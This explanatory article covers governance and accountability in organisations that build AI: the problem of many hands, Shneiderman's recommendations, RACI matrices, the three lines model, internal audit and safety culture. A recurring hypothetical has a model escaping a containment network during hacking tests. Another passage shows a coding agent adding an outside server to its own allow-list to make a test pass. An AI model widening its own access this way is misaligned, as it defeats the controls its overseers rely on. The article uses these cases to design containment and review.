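# Governance structures, responsibility and safety culture in organisations that build AI

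## The three levels at which AI organisations are governed

The governance of an organisation that builds artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the roles, rules, committees and reporting lines by which the organisation directs and checks itself, together with the outside bodies that check it. It determines who must make sure that an AI system is safe, fair, secure and open to scrutiny, and who must answer when the system falls short. Assigning these responsibilities is difficult in practice because a company promises "trustworthy AI" as a quality of the whole product, while hundreds of people each control a small part of the result. One group picks the training data, another trains the model, and others write the interface, the contract and the advertising.

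Trustworthy AI here means AI whose makers can show that it meets stated requirements, each precise enough for someone to check. One influential list of requirements comes from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group issued its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, along with an assessment list for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Its seven requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

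It is hard to assign any of the seven requirements to a single department. In *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary hiring platform that screens job applications. Data scientists train the language model, so they are responsible for fairness and bias. They work with domain experts to explain the model's decisions. Lawyers and regulators check transparency, traceability and non-discrimination, and the human resources department defines how the platform ranks candidates. Unfairness could enter through the ranking logic as easily as through the data, so at least two departments share responsibility for fairness. The researchers concede that turning the seven requirements into concrete instructions for developers remains difficult.

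### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and legal liability are easy to confuse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that their meanings overlap in philosophy as well. Here, responsibility is the duty to carry out a task or to see that a requirement is met. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from his work: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A company officer may be accountable for harm that someone else directly caused. Legal liability is narrower and covers the penalties and damages that the law attaches to conduct.

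A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the three levels differ. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road, but her phone had distracted her. Uber's managers were responsible for assessing the risks of testing, supervising operators, and guarding against the inattention that sets in when a machine usually works without help. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed the company's failures in all three of its responsibilities as contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture.

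The investigators could examine and judge Uber's conduct, which is a good part of accountability, but they could not punish anyone. The agency issues recommendations and does not assign fault, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in suits for damages over the accident. An Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*), and the company quickly settled with the victim's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). Criminal punishment went to the operator, who had the narrowest task of those involved. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (*The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Newsday, 2023).

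### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The classic case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Each person's mistake might have killed nobody without the other failures, and Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person.

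Helen Nissenbaum described the problem for software in 1996 and located it at four levels. Software comes out of institutions in which nobody is responsible for every development decision. Within them, separate groups of engineers write separate modules and bring in code from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them run on hardware that can itself fail. Nissenbaum and three other researchers later revisited the problem in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

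Machine learning adds handovers between groups of people. Cooper and colleagues describe a process in which some people formulate the problem and assemble the data, and may then pass the work to others who choose the type of model and the training procedure. Developers run the training many times and keep the version that scores best on a measure they chose. Other people monitor the model after release. Bias from the dataset can grow during model selection, when the people who chose the data may have moved on to other work. Many firms also start from another company's general-purpose model, which is itself the work of many people.

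AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, add more firms to the chain. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers of general-purpose models and of AI systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the outside tools agents rely on often come from firms that fit neither category.

Researchers disagree about how far the problem can be solved. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm back through a system's components as a technical challenge that engineers can address. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) conclude from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable. One reason they give is that nobody can sue an AI system or make it feel remorse, so blaming the system has no effect. They also describe "nominal responsibility",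 in which a person holds a duty on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. This came up in only three passages of the papers and three of the interviews, so the study is little guide to how common it is, but it is an obvious risk for any company that responds to a scandal by appointing someone.

These positions are closer than they look. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can become possible once the arrangement changes. Governance schemes are meant to change it by specifying in advance who keeps records, who reviews them and who outside the company may ask to see them.

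### Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations

Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Maryland who founded its Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory, published a three-level scheme for governing AI in a long journal article in October 2020 and a much shorter magazine version in August 2021. The scheme is part of his programme of "human-centered AI", which holds that designers can automate a system heavily and still leave people in control of it. Ethical principles were already plentiful, with more than 400 policy documents on responsible AI by his count, but he thought engineers and managers lacked guidance on what to do immediately when they had a deadline coming and a small budget. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) sets out 15 recommendations on one page, five each for the team that builds a system, the organisation that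 employs the team, and the industry around it.

| Level | Recommendation | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | Record what the system did and who changed it, so that analysts can reconstruct failures |
| | 2. Software engineering workflows | Adapt development to machine learning, from gathering users' needs to cleaning and labelling data |
| | 3. Verification and validation testing | Test on many benchmark tasks, with different datasets for each context of use |
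| | 4. Bias testing | Look for racial, gender and other biases, and involve the people concerned |
| | 5. Explainable user interfaces | Let users explore why the system reached a decision, so that they can challenge it |
| Organisation | 6. Leadership commitment | Restate the commitment to safety often and deal openly with failures |
| | 7. Hiring and training | Put safety into job descriptions and practise for failures |
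| | 8. Reporting of failures and near misses | Report regularly, including events that could have caused harm but did not |
| | 9. Internal review boards | Meet every month about past problems and future plans |
| | 10. Alignment with industry standards | Join standards groups and adopt their practices |
| Industry | 11. Government intervention and regulation | Regulate carefully, as governments did for car safety and fuel efficiency |
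| | 12. External audits by accounting firms | Review AI projects much as auditors review financial statements |
| | 13. Insurance | Compensate for failures and set conditions for cover |
| | 14. Civil society organisations | Press companies to improve, and develop ideas for practice as well as principle |
| | 15. Professional bodies and research institutes | Develop standards, policies and new methods |

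The team's aim is to produce reliable systems. The organisation's is to develop a safety culture, meaning the shared beliefs and habits that determine how it treats risk when safety conflicts with other goals. Accident researchers have several competing theories of what that involves. The industry level should deliver "trustworthy certification", though Shneiderman uses the word "certification" loosely. Strictly, a certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, product or person meets a published standard. Of his five outside groups, the accounting firms come closest to issuing one. Insurers and campaigners use other means, such as raising the price of cover or embarrassing a company in public.

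He openly borrows almost all of these ideas from other fields. The audit trail is modelled on the aircraft flight recorder, and he would like every robot to have one. Near-miss reporting is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System run by NASA, the US space agency, and the monthly review board comes from hospitals. He takes the external auditor from finance, where auditors often have close ties with a client's internal audit committee. He counts those ties as an advantage because they make the client more likely to act on the advice, though they could also make an auditor slow to give bad news. Insurers have long required builders to follow building codes, and he suggests a similar code for software.

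The clearest success he cites from AI itself came from outside pressure. Within two years, the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, got large technology companies to reduce racial and gender bias in their facial recognition products. This was one campaign about one defect that outsiders could measure themselves, so it offers little guidance on defects that only the company can see.

### Doubts about the scheme

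Shneiderman records objections at every level. Critics of the team practices think that innovation moves too fast for them and that most software teams cannot afford them. He answers that companies now release partially tested software, and that the extra effort is worthwhile because it reduces failures, injuries and costs. He may be right about the company's finances over several years, but his argument is less helpful to an engineer with a release due on Friday, who has to do the extra work now and may never see the savings, so someone above the team has to provide the time.

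Sceptics also expect schedules, budgets and competition to make managers' commitment to safety "modest and fleeting". In reply, he proposes annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, and admits that organisations may take years to mature. This reply depends on oversight at the industry level, because a company that writes its own safety report can also choose what goes into it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of technological disasters to AI, argues that without outside enforcement, a safety culture rests on voluntary promises that commercial incentives routinely undermine. It also describes a partial remedy from site reliability engineering, the software discipline of keeping large online services running. Leaders there often keep the power to override a safety decision, but using it is deliberately burdensome and obliges them to hold a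 review afterwards.

At the industry level, experts and leaders from companies often dominate professional organisations and may push for looser standards. Academic research centres can do little to counter this because their budgets and datasets are much smaller than those of the leading companies. Shneiderman recommends diverse membership and open reporting. His example of open reporting is the AI Incident Database of the Partnership on AI, which industry supports. Open reporting helps only to the extent that companies report incidents or outsiders discover them, so someone also needs the power to compel companies to report.

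That makes it odd to list government as one of five overseers, next to insurers and professional societies. Later presentations, such as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), give the scheme four levels, with government regulation as the fourth. *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) instead divides the work between governments, corporations and citizens, which gives the public its own place but tells a company less about how to organise itself. Shneiderman's list describes activities more than the roles responsible for them. One way to assign those roles is the three lines model, which divides risk work between those who build a system, those who set standards and monitor, and internal auditors.

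The larger reservation is that nobody tested the scheme before it was published. Shneiderman offered the 15 recommendations to provoke discussion, and in a companion paper, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he expects others to challenge the ideas, refine them and validate them with research. According to a Research Features profile, he thinks it unlikely that any industry will manage all 15 and expects wide adoption to take decades. The profile also gives two reasons why methods from older industries may not transfer easily. Engineers can test the parts of a self-driving car or a social media platform one by one, but the complete system needs a higher level of oversight. It also contains chips, software tools, training data and web services from many suppliers, any of which may change from one day to the next. A practice's success in aviation or hospitals is therefore a reason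 to try it in AI, but doesn't show how well it will work there.

Evidence about schemes like this one comes from laws, which state what organisations must do; company policies, which state what they intend to do; interviews, which record what staff notice; investigations, which explain the failures that somebody chose to investigate; and figures from other industries, which can show whether a practice reduced harm there. These sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found 20 interview passages about practitioners who had no contact with ethical guidelines or professional standards, or did not know of them, but none in the academic papers. Talk of AI as inevitable or too complex to govern appeared in 27 passages in the papers and four in the interviews. These counts do not measure how common either problem is. They may differ because engineers know whether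 a guideline ever reached their team, but may no longer notice their company's rhetoric.

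## Models for assigning responsibility inside a company

A company that adopts Shneiderman's recommendations still has to decide who carries out each one. The simplest tool is a responsibility matrix, a table that matches tasks to people. The three lines model arranges whole departments so that they check one another. A company can also combine smaller governance practices, such as ethics committees, from catalogues that researchers have compiled.

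Suppose a company wants to find out whether its new AI model can break into computers, so it lets the model attack practice targets on a closed network. A rule that the model must not reach any computer system outside that network is too vague to check, because people may disagree about whether downloading a program from a public software library breaks it. A more precise rule would let the test machines exchange data only with machines on an approved list, and would require the network to block and record every other attempt and alert a person on duty. Someone has to write this rule, and other people have to build the barriers, check them, watch the test and stop it if the model gets through.

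### The responsibility matrix

The most common matrix is called RACI, after its four roles. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) defines the responsible person as the one who completes a task and the accountable person as the one who answers for it. Consulted people give input before a decision, and informed people are told about it afterwards. Several people can share the work, but by convention only one is accountable for each task.

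British banking shows what can happen when no single person is responsible for a task. A parliamentary commission concluded that many senior bankers had worked with very little personal accountability. According to a summary by the FCA (2013), the UK's financial regulator, they claimed ignorance or "hid behind collective decision-making" when things went wrong. Both excuses are weaker when one named person is responsible for the task.

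A matrix for the network test might look like this:

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement | Risk team | Chief risk officer | Test engineers, security team | Everyone who runs tests |
| Build the barriers | Test engineers | Head of model testing | Security team | Risk team |
| Check the barriers before each test | Security team | Head of security | Test engineers | Head of model testing, risk team |
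| Stop the test | Operator or security officer on duty | Head of model testing | Nobody | Head of security, risk team |
| Report a failure | Operator on duty | Head of model testing | Security team, lawyers | Chief risk officer, internal audit, board, owner of the outside system |
| Audit the whole arrangement | Internal auditors | Chief audit executive | Risk team, security team | Board's audit committee |

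The head of model testing is also accountable for the requirement as a whole, and so has to explain an escape even if the model got out through a connection that the security team overlooked. In that case, the head of security has to explain the poor check.

Published matrices assign responsibilities differently. *HADA* (2025) fills one in for an AI tool that decides on loans, and notes that both the roles and their duties will differ between organisations. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has one for companies that run AI agents. Three people can trigger an emergency stop: the person who sets the system's objectives and limits, the policy auditor, and the chief information security officer. Only the first is accountable for it. Spreading the power to stop is sensible, since any one of them may be unavailable. The matrix also lists the business owner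 as someone to consult about the stop, which seems risky if it delays the stop when the model has already got into another organisation's server.

That matrix also departs from the one-owner rule when a new policy goes into use, making two people accountable and requiring both to sign. This makes it harder to release a bad policy, though each may sign because the other did.

A requirement tends to fail where a role is missing. If nobody is assigned to write it, the engineers decide for themselves what "outside" means, and may leave a software library reachable because the test runs better with it. If there is no separate checker, only the people who built the barriers inspect them, and they already believe they built them correctly. If nobody on duty may stop the test, an operator who sees an alert at night has to look for a manager. If nobody tells the other teams about a failure, the company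 repairs one network while a second team runs its tests on an unrepaired copy. If there is no auditor, the security team's checks can lapse during a busy month without the board hearing of it.

Overlaps are harder to notice than gaps because the table looks full. If the test engineers and the company's network department are both responsible for closing outside connections, each may assume the other has done it. If each keeps its own list of approved machines, an engineer whose test has stopped working may add a machine to the engineers' list without knowing why the network department left it off theirs.

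A matrix also goes out of date. *Designing Accountable Systems* recommends constantly realigning what people think their job is, what their colleagues think it is and what they actually do. It also notes that tools such as RACI are not based on a sophisticated body of scientific literature. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) suggests looking for evidence of clear roles in documents such as position descriptions, contracts and procedure manuals. If the matrix makes someone accountable for the barriers, but their job description mentions only delivering test results on time, the job description probably influences what they do more than the matrix does.

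Even an accurate matrix covers only part of accountability, because it shows who must answer but not who may question them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this gap in its own matrix, where outside bodies were not accountable for or consulted on anything, although every record was ultimately meant for them.

### The three lines model

A responsibility matrix can assign building a barrier and checking it to two people who share a manager and a deadline. The three lines model assigns these tasks to separate groups. Its origins are unclear, but bank regulators began to recommend it after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association, publishes the best-known version. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out who would sit in each line at an AI company. At the time,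 neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research labs appeared to use the model.

The first line is the people who do the research and build the products. They also manage the risks of that work, because they are closest to them. Responsibility runs up a chain of managers, from research project leads or product managers to the executive in charge of research or technology. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility between executives at the top, since this can dilute it. The first line reports to the board on the level of risk and whether the company is meeting its goals for reducing it. In the network test, the first line includes the engineers, the operators and the head of model testing.

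The second line monitors and challenges the first line and supplies expertise it lacks. It usually consists of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. The chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A team's line depends on what it does. Lawyers who only advise are in the second line, but those who are themselves responsible for compliance are in the first. Similarly, the security team in the example can be an independent checker only if it does not run the test network.

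Schuett is wary of giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This complicates the network test, because the people who best understand how a model might escape probably work in technical safety. A risk team recruited from banking would need their help to write a useful requirement.

The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the company but independent of its management. It examines the work of the first two lines and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. For the network test, auditors might compare the approved lists with the traffic logs for a sample of past runs. They would look for runs that began before the security check and for alerts that nobody followed up. They would also check whether staff follow the division into lines shown on the organisation chart.

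The model is meant to close gaps where nobody manages a particular risk. Schuett writes that these gaps can arise when a diffuse risk belongs to no one, when two teams each think the other is dealing with a risk, or when the person in charge lacks the expertise, information or time to manage it. He thinks it plausible that such gaps contributed to some of the failures in the AI Incident Database, but found no public data to confirm or rule this out.

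### Why the board needs internal auditors

A board of directors can replace the chief executive, but most of its outside members work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) treats this as a principal–agent problem in which the directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives have most of the information and may tell the directors what they want to hear.

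The chief risk officer is also an executive, so the role does not solve this. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report. For example, the chief risk officer might report that the company ran 40 network tests without an escape. An auditor might then discover that logging was switched off in six of them, so nobody knows what happened in those tests.

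Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have particular reasons to want this second opinion. Schuett points out that their tests may miss a dangerous capability, and that laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. The people who run the tests often also built the model, and they have an incentive to release it quickly. The companies' safety policies also promise to pause development if safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so staff are under pressure to find the safeguards adequate and may comply only superficially. Auditors could check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. They could also give employees a confidential way to report misconduct.

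Schuett cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 as a cautionary example. Board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. The example mainly shows how much can depend on what a board knows, and Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome.

He also concedes that auditors cause delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, and he expects that an audit would have found flaws and could have added weeks or months. He replies that rushed releases are expensive too, and cites Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That is a poor example, because an auditor of risk management would not normally check the answers in a product demonstration. The network test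 is a better example, because an escape could harm a company that never agreed to take part, and a week's delay is minor by comparison.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. Governance audits cost the least and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss technical problems. The credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it did not patch known weaknesses, and attackers exploited them. Similarly, a governance audit could find the responsibility matrix complete and signed but miss an open connection between the test network and the internet, which only an audit of the technical systems would find.

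Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major frontier model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would examine the test network about once for every three models. They suggest adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks where a company can afford them.

Outside auditors look more independent than a company's own, but they need access to material that the company may be reluctant to share. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists but keeps the most sensitive material with the company's own auditors. The specialists may then have to accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage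 by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence.

### Catalogues of governance practices

A company without the money or patience for three lines can start with individual practices. Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and their colleagues at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, have collected many of them. Their *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) drew on 159 studies and sorted the governance practices by Shneiderman's three levels. Their *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) widened the search to 205 academic and 69 industry sources. It presents each practice as a "pattern", a reusable solution to a common problem, and gives its benefits, drawbacks and known uses. By January 2023 the catalogue held 63 patterns, 24 of them about governance, according to *Developing Responsible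 Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023).

One model is an ethics committee that sets standard procedures and approves and monitors AI projects, but its members may lack the expertise to judge a particular case. A committee could reasonably decide whether the company should test its model's hacking skills at all, but it would be much less useful for checking the test network and could not stop a test at night. A committee also needs power over the decisions it reviews. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a governance council should be able to make decisions as well as recommend them.

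Another pattern is the role-level accountability contract, a formal agreement that sets out the limits of each role's responsibility and who is accountable when a system goes wrong. The *Roadmap* describes such contracts between a project team, the people who supply its data and the people who use the system. A contract can therefore bind people outside the company, which an internal matrix cannot do. If an outside firm hosts the test network, for example, the contract could require it to keep the approved list and to disconnect the machines on request. Inside a company, Lu and colleagues expect these contracts to keep developers thinking about ethics at every step, but warn that they may cause stress for employees at all levels. That stress might lead an engineer to check the barriers twice, or to hesitate to report that they failed.

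The catalogue is more useful than most collections of principles because it lists drawbacks. A code of ethics, for instance, relies on individuals to do the right thing with little monitoring, and ethical risk assessments are often one-off and dependent on subjective judgement.

The evidence for the patterns is weaker than one might expect from the number of sources. A "known use" shows that an organisation has adopted a practice, but it is little evidence of whether the practice reduced harm. The example for the accountability contract is a template for sharing Australian government data, which is quite different from holding an engineer to account for a model's behaviour. Surveys do not provide this evidence either. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combined a literature review with a questionnaire and ranked ethical oversight leaders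 and governance bodies for accountability among the most important of 20 factors. The ranking reflects what people in the field believe, but the study did not measure whether companies with these bodies produce safer systems.

### Objections and the evidence from banking

The three lines model has been in use for much longer, mainly in finance. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Among 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021, the figure was 88% overall and 96% in financial institutions.

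A common criticism of sharing responsibility among several people is that each may leave the work to the others. An engineer may take less care over the barriers that contain a model because the security team will check them, and the security team may take less care because the auditors come next. The single-owner rule partly addresses this by keeping the head of model testing accountable if a model escapes, however many people checked the network. The rule helps only if the company actually holds that person to account.

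*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, 2015) describes further weaknesses. As Schuett summarises them, companies have often rewarded the first line for profit over caution. The second line has worked too closely with the people it monitors and has lacked the skills to challenge them. Internal audit depends on individuals who may not be good enough. Other critics add that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

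In the network test, a technical remedy for this last problem would be to let the risk team read the traffic logs directly instead of receiving a weekly summary from the test engineers. The chief risk officer's access to the board offers some protection against pressure from above. Neither measure makes up for a lack of skill, since the risk team must still be able to interpret the logs.

Arndorfer and Minto propose adding a fourth line of financial supervisors and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. Opponents reply that more lines would overcomplicate the model. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, suggests that the model is already complicated enough with three. The difficulties it associates with the model include disputed accountabilities, isolated pockets of knowledge and excessive duplication,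 which are close to the problems that companies adopt the model to solve.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These results are encouraging but narrow, because the German survey was small and measured perceptions, and auditors are far more familiar with fraud than with AI models escaping. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that following first- and second-line practices was associated with better financial performance, but this does not show that the practices prevent harm.

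Schuett explains the shortage by noting that researchers cannot easily run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and that each company implements the model differently. He concludes that AI companies should ask how to implement the model effectively, not whether it is effective in general. This is reasonable advice for a manager, but it does not show that the model works. If every scandal at a bank with three lines is attributed to poor implementation, no scandal can count as evidence against the model. The case for using it in AI rests mostly on the plausible idea that people check other people's work more honestly than their own.

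### Central, embedded and mixed teams

Neither the matrix nor the three lines model specifies where in a company the specialists in responsible AI should work. *aiSTROM* (2021), a guide to AI strategy, describes three options for AI teams in general: a central team that serves the whole organisation, specialists in each department, or a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement that divides specialists between a central team and the departments.

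In some companies, central teams decide which AI ideas to pursue, assess proposed uses, staff projects and ensure compliance with regulation, according to *Making the Right Thing* (2025). Other central teams only advise, and may struggle to be noticed. In *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), which draws on interviews with 23 practitioners from ten organisations, a manager who ran a central programme at a large technology company said that some teams arrived with a list of possible harms, some came because they had to, and others did not know the programme existed. Central decisions can also leave engineers with few ethical questions to consider, and one engineer found that these were settled before a project reached him.

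In other companies, employees took up the work themselves, and one interviewee called them "responsible innovation vigilantes". They could choose the issues that mattered for their own product, but they did the work on top of their normal jobs, often without recognition. At least two interviewees described giving up the work. The study recommends a "middle-out" arrangement, with champions inside the teams and support from the centre.

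For the network test, a central team could write one requirement for the whole company, so that laboratories do not each invent their own. A specialist embedded in a laboratory would know which tests really need an outside connection and would hear about shortcuts in casual conversation, but would also depend on the goodwill of colleagues who want results quickly. A mixed arrangement could place the specialist in the laboratory but leave pay and promotion to the central team. It would need a clear responsibility matrix, because tasks can get lost when one person has two managers.

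Building a rule into the tools staff already use may matter more than where the specialist sits in the company. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) examined companies with semi-independent business units, where central teams often provided tools and templates without requiring anyone to use them. Staff were more likely to use those built into platforms they already worked with. A standard test environment that will not start without an approved list would therefore probably have more effect than a well-written policy on the company's internal website. Interviewees in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) also wanted accountability built into their workflows, along with ways to hold teams to their commitments. All of this evidence comes from observation and interviews, and none of these studies compared how much harm the different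 arrangements prevented.

### When AI agents do the engineering

These models assume that the person who does the work can later explain it, but in software this is less and less often true. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which cites the figure, points out that companies designed code review for human authors, whom a colleague could question afterwards. Reviewers cannot question an AI agent after its session ends.

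Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a network test that keeps failing. The agent finds that the test needs a file from an outside server and adds the server to the approved list. The addition is one line among several hundred. A second engineer, who has 30 other changes to review that day, approves it. Every box in the responsibility matrix still has a name in it, but no person decided to open the network to that server.

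*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity. Authority is the formal right to trigger the decision. Capacity is the ability to reconstruct, in the time available, what went into the decision and how it might fail, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. In this case, the second engineer had authority but no capacity, and the approval was what the paper calls "ritual review", in which the reviewer's action no longer depends on understanding. Training would help only a little, because capacity also depends on time. This closely resembles the "nominal responsibility" that Nguyen and colleagues described, except that the person there lacks the authority to intervene. The paper's argument is conceptual and does not establish how often such vacuums occur.

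*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines the documentation of four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers. It follows a code change from when the task is assigned to when the change is released, and records who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. GitHub's Copilot agent cannot approve or merge its own changes. Where a company requires approvals, approval from the person who assigned the task does not count towards the required number. Cursor can approve a change itself if the risk falls below a threshold the customer has set. Its terms of service nevertheless make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion, and the approval record looks the same whether a person or the software made the judgement.

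Even a compulsory human check may achieve little, since people can click the required button without reading. None of the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected describes a record showing that users did the checking their terms require. However, their study covers only what companies publish, not what engineers do, and it is easy to be wrong about what documentation lacks. Other readers refuted five of the eight such claims that Farrag and Saber had made. The finding that the terms make users responsible is better supported. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared the terms of widely used coding tools and concluded that such policies fit poorly with increasingly autonomous development.

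Code review approvals were an imperfect record even before agents began writing code. Farrag and Saber cite an older study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which only 14% concerned defects, half as many as suggested general improvements to the code. When agents write the code, there is more of it to review and no human author who might remember why a line is there.

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) offers the most practical suggestions. Teams can list the kinds of choices that an agent must not make alone and instruct it to stop and ask. They can limit each change to a size that one person can read, require a second reviewer for sensitive choices, and name a human owner for tests, build scripts and other checks. No study has tested these measures with software teams. For the closed network, they would mean a named owner for the approved list, a rule that no agent may edit it, and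 a second reviewer from the security team for every change. The rule should be a technical block as well as an instruction, because it is unclear whether agents follow the ethical instructions that developers already put in their configuration files. A block protects only the files it covers, and someone may forget to include one.

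## What accident research and workplace studies say about safety culture

A company can give someone the authority to stop a dangerous test, but whether that person uses it while colleagues are waiting for the results depends partly on how they expect those colleagues and their managers to react. Safety culture is the usual name for the beliefs and habits behind such choices, and researchers have argued about it for four decades. Sociologists and investigators have reconstructed single disasters in detail, while psychologists have surveyed ordinary workplaces and counted injuries. The disasters are closer than workplace injuries to what people fear from AI, but the surveys allow better comparisons.

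### The definition that followed Chernobyl

Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their report on the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Others adopted the term without agreeing on its meaning, so the experts defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), often called INSAG-4. They described it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

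Managers and staff each provide one part of such a culture. Managers must state in writing that safety overrides production and schedules where necessary, keep reporting lines clear, and employ enough experienced people that nobody has to rush safety work. Large organisations also need an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior management, much like the second line in the three lines model. Staff must do more than follow procedures, because the experts thought good practices were not enough if people carried them out mechanically.

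Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so the IAEA experts proposed judging an organisation's safety culture by its visible signs. Because they expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", they added a long list of questions for self-examination, which they did not intend as a yes-or-no checklist.

The definition is hard to test because it describes a result, namely that safety gets the attention it deserves. Anyone looking back at an accident can therefore conclude that the culture was deficient. There is still no universal definition, according to RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for the British rail industry that lists several, including "the way we do things around here". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general and otherwise hardly differs from the original. An AI company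 could adopt it unchanged, which is convenient but also a sign of how little it specifies.

Chernobyl shows why studies of safety culture should look beyond the operators. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, describes how the Soviet leadership demanded that the industry build nuclear plants faster, and how the industry came to ignore design flaws. Before the accident, the plant postponed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift then ran the test that night without recognising how dangerous the reactor's condition had become. The IAEA's advisers at first put much of the blame on the operators. In 1992 they gave more weight to the reactor's design and found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants.

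### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

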